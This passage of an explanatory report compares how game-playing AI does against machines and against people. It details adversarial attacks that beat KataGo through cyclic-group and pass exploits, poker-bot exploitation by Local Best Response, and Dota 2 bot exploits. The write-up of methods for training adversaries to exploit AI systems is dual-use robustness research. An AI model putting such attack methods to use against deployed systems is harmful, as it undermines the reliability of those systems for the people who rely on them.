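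Kaufman tests new networks and search methods mainly against human-like networks, and the team relies on these tests when it decides what to release. When search-contempt went live, Kaufman (2025) reported in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* that it did substantially better against bots at all four standard handicaps, but said that its effect on people remained to be seen. Online results later improved too. In December 2025 a larger queen-odds network gained about 50 points against bots, and early results suggested a similar or larger gain against people.

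A commenter on the Lichess analysis noted that Maia, a human-like network, ignores the time control, as far as they knew. If so, testing against Maia instead of people would miss the effect of thinking time, which may be worth several hundred points in the rook-odds results.

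## Go: losing positions that self-play does not teach

Leela's developers improved their odds bots by giving the engine a more realistic model of its opponent. Wang and colleagues used a similar idea to train their adversary, the program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary found a type of position that KataGo misjudges so badly that it loses games it was winning easily.

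### Groups, liberties and loops

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Players score points for the area of the board they control, White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the higher score wins.

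In the main attack, KataGo's stones form a closed loop around a small group of the adversary's stones, and more of the adversary's stones surround the loop from outside. Wang and colleagues call the loop a cyclic group. KataGo has plenty of time to save the loop, but its network rates it as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary then captures the loop, which removes enough stones to decide the game.

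The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, analysed a typical example. KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90% before move 10. On move 20 the adversary started building a square of four stones that looked dead. From move 74 it spent more than a hundred moves surrounding the KataGo stones that had formed a loop around the square. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the loop and won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

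In most of these games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% almost throughout. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts the same liberties several times and therefore rates the group as very safe. The network is convolutional, so it combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Under Wu's hypothesis, information about liberties travels around the loop, and the network doesn't detect when it returns to a point already counted.

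The team tested whether the loop caused the error by comparing pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the loop but didn't change the best move, and changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. The difference was clearest in two or three parts of the network's 26th layer, and later training on cyclic positions changed those parts. This is good evidence that the loop triggers the error, but it doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

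KataGo has little chance to correct the mistake through self-play. Cyclic groups are very rare in normal play, so few training games contain one. When one does appear, both players presumably evaluate it as safe because they are copies of the same program, so neither is likely to attack it.

### How the adversary learned

The adversary started as a small network with random settings and played against a frozen KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. During its search, it used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not use the numbers inside it, which is called grey-box access.

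These predictions are accurate when KataGo plays without search, choosing its moves straight from the network, but they underestimate KataGo when it searches. Pelrine looked at ten games that the adversary lost and found four in which it could have captured the loop but let it escape. In some of these, the adversary apparently played as if KataGo would not defend.

An adversary that started as a random network would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn very little. The team therefore trained it first against early, weak versions that KataGo's developers had published, and moved on to a stronger version each time the adversary won often enough. Once the adversary could beat the strongest network playing without search, the team raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move.

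The first adversary this process produced won differently. It took one corner of the board and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, evaluated the position as won and passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and the computer rules in use gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points one move before losing by 86.

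This could be called a technicality, since human players would agree at the end that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, but Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had set it to use them. The pass attack is still the much weaker of the two results, because it stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions a move. The team also patched KataGo so that it could not pass until its only legal moves were inside its own secure territory, and the pass adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

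The team repeated the training against the patched KataGo, and the new adversary learned the cyclic attack. Its training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics processor used for AI training. KataGo's took at least 15,881 days, so the adversary used at most 14.0% as much compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later put KataGo's figure at 21,681 days, which lowers the share to about 10%. A less-trained version of the adversary was nearly as good. The team's summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), reports that it won 94 of 100 games with 8% of KataGo's training compute.

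### The results, and a cycle

The fully trained adversary used 600 visits a move in all of these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched KataGo) | 1,048 | 1,048 (100%) |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 973 (97.3%) |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best human players at about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it needs over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. The win rate against it at that setting comes from only fifty games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, though even 58% would be remarkable against a program that strong.

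More search helps KataGo, but the adversary partly offsets this by setting deeper traps. In games it won against KataGo at 10 million visits, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. In five positions that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move when allowed a billion.

The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice level.

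The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the results form a cycle. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among strong players. Under the Elo formula, a 97.3% score puts the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. A rating based only on those games would therefore rank it as the strongest Go player in the world, even though it plays at a novice level.

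The novices had an advantage because the adversary chose its moves as if it were facing KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model of the novices would have helped it much, because their adversaries often did badly even against other versions of KataGo. The finished cyclic adversary, for example, did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but not against a much earlier and weaker one. Pelrine's explanation is that the early version also failed to recognize the trap, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some happened to save the loop.

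### A person plays the attack

Pelrine learned the plan from the adversary's games and played it unaided. The player first places a small group where the program will surround it, then encircles the program's loop of stones from a distance, making the capture certain before the program reacts. Meanwhile, the player must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

Pelrine's main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest bot then available on KGS, where it held the highest official rank, 9 dan. *Human games*, a page of the project's website, reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games under the server's standard conditions for people. The attack also worked in the game Pelrine lost, but the bot had enough points left to win.

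Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start. A top human player with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. The attack also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each, but one listed game against each is too few to estimate how often it works at that level.

*Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, along with KataGo, as vulnerable to the attack. Without further training, the machine adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Both rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

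Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, a much better result than the adversary's. The conditions were easier for Pelrine, since Leela Zero used 4,096 visits in those games and up to 40,000 against the adversary. But the adversary also chose its moves as if Leela Zero were KataGo, whereas a person who understands the plan can adapt it to a new opponent. A low win rate for a transferred machine attack is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe from people who know the plan.

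KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before their machine search did. Games against the other leading programs would probably not have exposed these weaknesses, because those programs misjudge the same positions and are unlikely to play toward them.

### Training on the attack

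In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. Wu chose these positions by hand and spent hours adding pairs of examples in which similar groups had different numbers of liberties. By May 2023 the original adversary won 118 of 2,000 games against the newest network without search, and none of 400 when the network used search.

Wu, writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* on a Go forum, cautioned that most of the early improvement was in positions close to the final capture. He thought a player who made the outcome inevitable much earlier could probably still exploit the network.

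Wang and colleagues soon confirmed this by training their adversary further against the updated networks. It then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing loops. But its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so the further training had fitted it to a new opponent without making it better at Go in general.

Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against KataGo's later networks. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits.

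A second adversary beat the same network 91% of the time at 512 visits without using a loop. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It then needs to recapture one stone but can't, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack became much less effective above about 1,000 visits, so it was a much smaller threat to a program with time to search more.

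In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the first adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made KataGo form a bigger, longer loop. The new adversary won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

KataGo learned to beat each published attack within months, but a new variant of the loop still worked. Tseng and colleagues point out that an amateur can beat all the cyclic attacks they illustrate by capturing the stones inside the loop first. They did not test the larger KataGo networks that began to appear in May 2024, because their software would have needed changes.

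### An arms race and a different network

After a single round of training, the attacker can still adapt to the updated KataGo, so Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained on 82% self-play games and 18% games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, the final KataGo won all but a few percent of its games against every adversary it had trained against.

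The defended program had not trained against the ninth adversary, which won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The team also trained a separate attacker without using any of the intermediate programs, which is closer to an outsider's situation. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the defended program's training compute. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

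The defence made new attacks harder when the program searched deeply. It also weakened the program in ordinary play, by about 107 Elo points against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. A rating list built from normal engine games would rank the defended program below the original and would not measure its added resistance to attack.

The remaining possible cause of this weakness was the convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits it reached ninth place on KGS, but an adversary trained against it won 78% of games at the same setting.

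The transformer made the same kind of mistake even on an 11-by-11 board. In one position that Black was winning, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% with 512 visits. Swapping one stone to break the loop lowered that estimate to 1.7%. Increasing the search to 2,048 visits corrected the error in the original position.

Wu's hypothesis might describe how the error arises in KataGo, but a convolutional design can't be necessary for it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only meets an opponent with the same strength and the same way of thinking may never explore these positions. They did not test this directly, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would handle them correctly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer designs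 was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable.

The transformer experiment also shows that a higher rating does not mean a program is less vulnerable to this kind of attack. As training went on, the program became stronger at normal Go but lost more often to the original cyclic adversary. A smaller convolutional network, trained for comparison, followed the same pattern. Someone who tracked only games against other programs would have seen both improve steadily.

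### Which attacks people could copy

Pelrine tried to reproduce the new attacks by hand after studying the adversaries' games. Tseng and colleagues report the number of attempts for some of them, which makes these results more informative than a list of wins:

| Attack | Trained adversary | Pelrine |
|---|---|---|
| Gift, December 2023 network | 91% at 512 visits | Won with no search; failed at 256 and 512 visits |
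| First new loop, December 2023 network | 65% at 4,096 visits | Won at 512 visits after more than 20 attempts |
| Bigger loop | 56% at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network | Won at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, on the third attempt |
| Loop, vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits | Won at 65,536 visits; the easiest of the four |

The machine's win rate with an attack was a poor guide to how hard the attack was for a person to carry out. The gift attack had the highest win rate in the table, but Pelrine could not make it work against a KataGo that searched. The attack succeeds only if KataGo rates taking the gift highly enough to play it but does not search the few moves further that would reveal the consequences. That requires a careful balance across the whole board, which the adversary managed better than Pelrine.

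A bigger loop is a simpler goal that a person can aim for without knowing KataGo's exact preferences. Anyone who wants to learn how human opponents will use a weakness found by a machine should therefore have people try to exploit it, and should record how many attempts they need.

### Access and ordinary players

Once the strategy exists, a player can use it without access to the opponent's network. Pelrine had no access to the network behind JBXKata005, and other people have used cyclic attacks against FineArt, whose code is not public. Training the adversary required running KataGo's network millions of times, but KataGo is free to download, so anyone with enough computing power could do the same.

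It is also fair to doubt that ordinary players would have found the attack, since KataGo was in public use for years without a known case. During those years, its record against machines was a good guide to its results against people. But finding a strategy is much harder than copying one. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* was written by someone who first assumed that the adversary must be a brilliant all-round player and that no human could repeat what it did, and who later admitted to being wrong about both.

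The forum discussion where lightvector posted mentions a 5-kyu player, an amateur ranked far below Pelrine's opponents, who reported using the weakness successfully on another server. This suggests that the attack is not limited to experts, but one self-reported success isn't enough to estimate how many such players could do it regularly.

Human players can expose some weaknesses without a machine search. Tseng and colleagues paid two professionals to play their vision-transformer program, which beat Yilun Yang in a single game. Ryan Li played it twice and opened the first game with the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner sequence that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed. Wu had fixed this in KataGo by adding positions from the sequence to its training, but the new program had no such training. It fell behind early and lost. The researchers asked Li to avoid the sequence in the second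 game, and the program won.

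## Poker: bots that nearly tie with each other and lose heavily to a tailored opponent

In poker, researchers beat several leading competition bots with a fairly simple calculation that needs no training, whereas the adversary that beat KataGo needed a lot. The calculation requires the bot's complete strategy, meaning the probability of each action with every possible hand. Because poker results are amounts won or lost, a bot's losses to this calculation can be compared with its results against other bots and against people.

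### The game and its unit

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker. One player puts in a forced bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much, the small blind. Each receives two private cards. After a round of betting, three public cards are dealt (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each deal. Players can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. A player with no bet to match can check, which means passing without betting. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins.

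In research matches, the big blind is usually 100 chips and both players start every hand with 20,000. Researchers measure winnings in milli-big-blinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, or mbb/hand. A player who always folds immediately loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/hand. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb/hand sizable.

No-limit hold'em is enormous because players can bet any amount. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition*, puts its tree of possible play at 10^165 points, compared with about 10^17 for limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed.

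### Solving a smaller game

For years, the strongest bots solved a much smaller version of the game, called an abstraction, and played that solution in the real one. *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* (Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, Carnegie Mellon University, 2015) describes one such bot, Tartanian7. On each round after the first, Tartanian7 sorted the possible hands into 30,000 groups of similar hands and treated the hands in each group as identical. It also allowed only a few bet sizes, most of them fractions of the pot.

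The program then solves the small game using a form of self-play called counterfactual regret minimization. At each decision, it tracks each action's regret, which is roughly how much more it would have won by always choosing that action. It chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets are 3 for calling, 1 for raising and −2 for folding, it calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. Its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium of the small game. Tartanian7 trained for 1,200 hours on 961 processor cores.

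An equilibrium of the small game can be a poor strategy in the full one. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues tracked this in limit hold'em in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011). As training went on, exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then slowly rose, even while it kept falling in the small game.

A bot also has to interpret bets that don't exist in its small game. Suppose the opponent bets x, which lies between two allowed sizes, A and B, all measured as fractions of the pot. Tartanian7 and its successor, Claudico, treated the bet as A with probability

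f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and as B otherwise. In Ganzfried's example, the opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, so x is 0.2. The nearest allowed sizes are 0, a check, and 0.25. The formula gives 0.05 / (0.25 × 1.2), or one sixth, so one time in six the bot continues as if its opponent had checked.

From then on, the bot has the wrong pot size and misjudges whether a call is worthwhile. In one hand, Claudico had an ace and a four of the same suit and had put in nearly 10,000 chips. It had interpreted the opponent's raise as a smaller one, so it followed a strategy for a pot in which it had invested about 7,000, and folded. Calling required only about a 25% chance of winning, and Claudico had about 33% against the opponent's pair of nines.

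In another hand, the opponent's raise was slightly smaller than any in the abstraction. Claudico had about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, and it did so. It later folded a good hand after putting in three quarters of its chips. Adding more bet sizes would reduce such errors but make the abstraction harder to solve.

### The Annual Computer Poker Competition

Most evidence about these bots' strength came from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006 with five teams (Littman and Zinkevich, *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*). The competition ranks bots in two ways (Spice, 2016, *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*). One ranking adds up each bot's winnings against all the others. The other, the instant run-off, repeatedly eliminates the bot with the lowest winnings against those still in.

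Rankings by total winnings and by run-off can differ widely. In 2017, a bot called PokerBot5 came second on total winnings, averaging 327 mbb/hand, but only fifth in the run-off, where it lost an average of 209 mbb/hand to the bots placed above it, according to the organisers' announcement, *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*.

Tartanian7 won both rankings in 2014, beating all 13 opponents by an average of 479 mbb/hand. But three of them lost 980, 1,474 and 1,819, more than if they had folded every hand. Without those three, the average is 195. The three closest opponents lost only 20 to 33.

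The top of the 2016 competition was just as close. Baby Tartanian8, also from Carnegie Mellon, won the run-off. Slumbot lost to it by 12 mbb/hand, and Act1 lost to the other two by an average of 17. The margin in every match among the three was within 24. The organisers had originally placed Baby Tartanian8 third. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, explained that the extra matches between the top four had all used the same sequence of cards, and corrected the order after running new matches.

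These margins measure how well the bots did against programs built in much the same way. All three solved an abstraction, and none was designed to look for its opponents' mistakes. Some choices that improved the bots' results in the competition may have made them easier to exploit.

Tartanian7, for example, rounded its computed probabilities. If the probability of folding was high enough, it always folded, and otherwise it generally took the most likely action. In tests against two top bots from 2013, this raised its average win rate from 20 to 71 mbb/hand. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such rounding can increase exploitability, but suggest that opponents may struggle to take advantage of it. However, Ganzfried cites a limit hold'em bot that became less exploitable with moderate rounding.

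Baby Tartanian8 relied on rounding even more. Its full strategy took up 16 terabytes, but the competition allowed only 200 gigabytes, so the bot always chose a single action in each situation after the first betting round (Brown and Sandholm 2016, *Baby Tartanian8*).

### Local Best Response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced Local Best Response (LBR), a method for finding out how much such a bot could lose. LBR plays ordinary hands against the bot and chooses each action in three steps.

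1. LBR keeps a probability for each of the bot's possible hands. There are 1,326 two-card combinations, and LBR begins by treating all those that don't include its own cards as equally likely.
2. Whenever the bot acts, LBR multiplies each hand's probability by the bot's known probability of taking that action with that hand. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. If the bot raises with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones, and the two were equally likely, a raise makes a strong hand 80% likely.
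3. On its own turn, LBR calculates the expected winnings from folding, calling and several sizes of raise. It accounts for the chance that the bot folds immediately, but assumes that otherwise both players will check or call until the end. It chooses the action with the highest value.

Folding counts as zero. Let P be the pot, c the cost of calling, and w LBR's chance of winning against the bot's possible hands. For a raise of r more chips, let f be the chance that the bot folds and v LBR's chance of winning if it doesn't. The other two values are:

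Call: wP − (1 − w)c

Raise: fP + (1 − f)[v(P + r) − (1 − v)(c + r)]

Suppose there are 1,000 chips in the pot, no bet to match, and LBR wins 30% of the time. Checking is worth 300 chips. If LBR bets 1,000, the bot folds 70% of the time, and LBR wins only 10% of the hands in which it is called. The bet is worth 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 2,000 − 0.9 × 1,000) = 490, so LBR bluffs. If the bot folded only 40% of the time, the same bet would lose 20 chips on average, and LBR would check. LBR can make this choice correctly because it has the bot's exact folding frequency.

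LBR's winnings, like those of any legal strategy, are only a lower bound on exploitability. The gap can be large because LBR looks only one action ahead. Against a player who always calls, the best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand by waiting for all the cards and then betting everything with the better hands. LBR won only about 34 when it could bet from the start, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead. It won about 49 when it had to wait until the third round to bet.

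Lisý and Bowling therefore tried several settings against four competition bots:

| Bot | Loss when LBR could only fold or call, from the first round (mbb/hand) | Largest loss found (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

After allowing for sampling error, each bot could lose more than 3,180 mbb/hand, over four times what a player would lose by folding every hand. The winner of the 2016 competition is missing because its developers could not support the test before the paper's deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable because of its rounding.

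The bots' trouble with unfamiliar bets explains only part of these losses. LBR beat Slumbot by 4,020 while raising only with pot-sized and all-in bets, which such bots' small games almost always include. Against Hyperborean 2014, letting LBR also make bets from outside the bot's small game did not increase the loss. Lisý and Bowling conclude that grouping the cards did more damage than limiting the bet sizes.

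Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, instead blames the translation of bets. That fits the results for another bot Lisý and Bowling tested, which did not group its cards but allowed very few bet sizes. LBR could not beat it using only those sizes but won 2,403 mbb/hand when it could use more. But Lisý and Bowling's explanation better fits the competition bots' results.

### Near-ties with very different exploitability

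Moravčík and colleagues, who created DeepStack, use Slumbot and Act1, along with the rock-paper-scissors pair described earlier, to show that head-to-head results are a poor guide to exploitability. The two bots were within 20 mbb/hand of each other in direct play, but the researchers report that Act1 was 1,300 mbb/hand less exploitable. Their own table gives largest losses of 4,020 for Slumbot and 3,302 for Act1, a difference of only 718. Even that difference is uncertain, because both figures are lower bounds and Act1 may have weaknesses that LBR missed.

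Limit hold'em provides firmer evidence, because it is small enough for an exact answer. Johanson and colleagues found shortcuts that reduced the calculation to about 76 days on one processor, and applied it to bots from the 2010 competition. Their results include:

| Limit hold'em bot | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/hand) | Exploitability (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
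| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |

The four bots were within nine mbb/hand of each other in these matches, but PULPO was almost three times as exploitable as Hyperborean. PULPO still won the most in total that year, and Rockhopper won the run-off, according to the University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group (2010). PULPO's design gave up some safety to win more from weak opponents.

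Over longer periods, competition results and exploitability improved together. The Alberta group's entries became steadily less exploitable from 2007 to 2010 as it solved larger abstractions. Competitive pressure seems to have helped, although the order of finish in a single year was weak evidence of which bot was least exploitable.

DeepStack avoids much of the problem by not storing a complete strategy. Each time it acts, it solves the next part of the game from the actual cards and pot, using a neural network to estimate the value of later play. It doesn't need to replace an opponent's bet with a similar one. LBR lost to DeepStack in all four main settings, by 383 to 775 mbb/hand.

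LBR's failure to beat DeepStack doesn't prove that DeepStack has no weaknesses, because LBR can miss them. Against the bot with ungrouped cards, LBR lost 536 mbb/hand when it used only the few bet sizes in that bot's model of the game, although a full best response limited to the same sizes would have won 90 mbb/hand. But with a wider choice of bets, LBR beat that bot heavily and still failed against DeepStack.

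DeepStack also did well against people. In late 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 self-described professionals from 17 countries and won 492 mbb/hand, or 486 after an adjustment for luck. After the adjustment, it was ahead of all eleven players who completed the requested 3,000 hands, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of them. These matches gave each player little time to find a weakness, but another program, Libratus, beat four heads-up specialists in a longer match the following January.

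### Claudico against four professionals

After Tartanian7's win in 2014, Tuomas Sandholm, who led the Carnegie Mellon team, told the magazine Card Player that the program was "a bit of a nuclear weapon for poker." The university then arranged a match between Claudico, an improved version of the program, and four of the world's best heads-up players. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, writes that the team had no idea what to expect, because all its earlier experiments had been against competition bots.

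Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk each played 20,000 hands at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. They finished $732,713 ahead. The dollars were only a way of keeping score, and the players shared a real prize fund of $100,000. With a big blind of 100 chips, the win rate is:

732,713 chips / 80,000 hands = 9.16 chips per hand = 0.0916 big blinds per hand = 91.6 mbb/hand

Ganzfried reports this margin as 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, and Moravčík and colleagues give it as 91 mbb/hand. It is nearly twice what professionals consider sizable, but smaller than the 139 mbb/hand by which Kim had won a recent 15,000-hand challenge against another specialist.

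To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers paired the players and gave each one the cards that Claudico held against their partner. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) gives the individual results, from which we can work out each pair's win rate. Li finished $529,033 ahead and Kim $70,491 ahead, so together they won about 150 mbb/hand. Polk won $213,671 but his partner, Les, lost $80,482, so together they won about 33 mbb/hand.

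Carnegie Mellon announced a "statistical tie," and Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* also reported a draw. Polk disagreed, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* he doubted that the researchers would have called it a tie if Claudico had been ahead. The players won on nine of the 13 full days. If the sides were evenly matched, the humans would still win at least nine days about 13% of the time, so the daily record adds little evidence beyond the total.

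Ganzfried called the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans," significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If the test was a standard two-sided one, equally strong sides would produce a gap this large between 5% and 10% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the humans' true win rate would run from slightly below zero to somewhere between 180 and 200 mbb/hand.

Sandholm was therefore right that the result missed the usual threshold, but calling it a "tie" is misleading. The data fit a large human advantage much better than a Claudico advantage of any size. As Moravčík and colleagues point out, even 80,000 hands may be too few to distinguish players whose skill differs considerably.

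Some of Claudico's weaknesses came from its abstraction. Polk thought its biggest flaw was misreading the size of the pot. Claudico solved the last betting round afresh during play, using the correct pot size, and Polk considered this its strongest part. But even in that round, it grouped hands by their chance of winning. When the public cards include three spades, a weak hand with a spade is a better bluff than one without, because the opponent is less likely to have a flush. Claudico put both kinds of hand in the same group, and once bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 without holding a spade.

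Partway through the match, the team removed the largest bets from Claudico's options for the last betting round. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' analysis, those bets had been making money. The 91.6 is therefore an average over at least two versions of Claudico.

### Comparing the two losses

The smallest loss to LBR is about 35 times the rate at which Claudico lost to the professionals. This ratio doesn't measure what share of Claudico's weaknesses the professionals found, because Lisý and Bowling did not test Claudico and none of their four bots played in the Pittsburgh match. Claudico used an abstraction, so it would probably have lost heavily to LBR too, but its way of playing the last round might have reduced the loss.

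LBR could also look up what the bot would do with every hand, information that no human opponent gets. The professionals saw only Claudico's actions and the cards it showed at the end of some hands. They had watched Tartanian7 beforehand and studied Claudico's play at night, but still had to infer its strategy from a limited number of hands. Johanson and colleagues thought that an opponent without a bot's complete strategy would be unlikely to win even 135 mbb/hand from the least exploitable limit bot.

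A bot can therefore lose heavily to LBR and still play well against people. Brown and Sandholm believed that Baby Tartanian8 played at an expert professional level, based on its competition results and experiments against human players. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable. Both can be true as long as its human opponents can't see its strategy or work it out from the hands they play.

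## Human opponents who learn during a match

How much of a program's strategy people can work out depends on how long they play against it and whether they compare notes. They remember what worked, try it again and tell each other, and they have plenty of time to do so when a program keeps repeating an error, as Rybka did near the 50-move limit. A fixed test program such as Baby Tartanian8 plays its last hand by the same strategy as its first, so extra hands against it make a score more precise but don't help it improve.

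### One discovery among many players

Suppose each player has a 0.001 chance of finding a system's weakness, and 10,000 people play it without talking to each other. On average, ten of them will find it, and the chance that nobody does is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

The system from the earlier worked example scores 94.5% normally and 10% against opponents who know the trick. If only the ten people who found the trick use it, the overall score barely drops, to 94.4%. If they publish it and a fifth of all players learn it, the score falls to 77.6%.

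A small test would probably miss a weakness that each tester has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding. With 100 independent testers, the chance that at least one finds it is 9.5%, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 testers.

These sums assume that players search independently and that each player's chance of finding the weakness is known to be 0.001. If there is instead a 1% chance that a tenth of players can find it and a 99% chance that nobody can, the average is still 0.001 per player, but the chance that anyone succeeds is only 1%. KataGo's weakness may have been one that nobody could find unaided, since years of public use produced no known case before the machine search.

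Players quickly found weaknesses in a bot that OpenAI built for Dota 2, an online game in which each player controls a hero and tries to destroy the other side's buildings. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a one-against-one version that beat Sumail, a top player of that format, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let people at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against it and try to win by any means.

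Human players found three kinds of winning strategy against the bot. Some got dozens of computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map while the bot's tower fell. Others bought two cheap items that made them faster than the bot and used the speed for an early kill. Several strong players killed it at the start by landing three to five precise attacks in quick succession. Many players could copy the first two strategies from a description, but the third takes a lot of skill and would probably spread much less.

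### Libratus against four professionals

Libratus, Claudico's successor, is the clearest poker case in which success against machines carried over to people. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jimmy Chou, Dong Kim, Jason Les and Daniel McAulay, all specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* gives its final lead as $1,766,250 in chips. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is:

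1,766,250 chips / 120,000 hands = 14.72 chips per hand = 147 mbb/hand

In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002 for Libratus's win over its human opponents, treating hands as independent. This implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 225 mbb/hand for its win rate, so luck is a poor explanation. Libratus also finished ahead of each player individually.

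Each of the four professionals was guaranteed $20,000, and a further $120,000 depended on how far each finished ahead of the worst of them. This gave them a reason to keep discoveries to themselves, but Chou said in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) that they shared notes every day and looked for weaknesses together.

Brown and Sandholm had tested several versions of Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier competition bot. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

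| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| Precomputed strategy only | −8 ± 15 |
| Precomputed strategy, with unlikely actions removed in the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| Re-solving during play, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| Full re-solving during play | 63 ± 28 |

Re-solving means calculating a new strategy during play for the rest of the hand, as DeepStack does. Libratus starts re-solving by the third betting round and treats every possible hand separately, which avoids the errors that cost Claudico so much in the later rounds.

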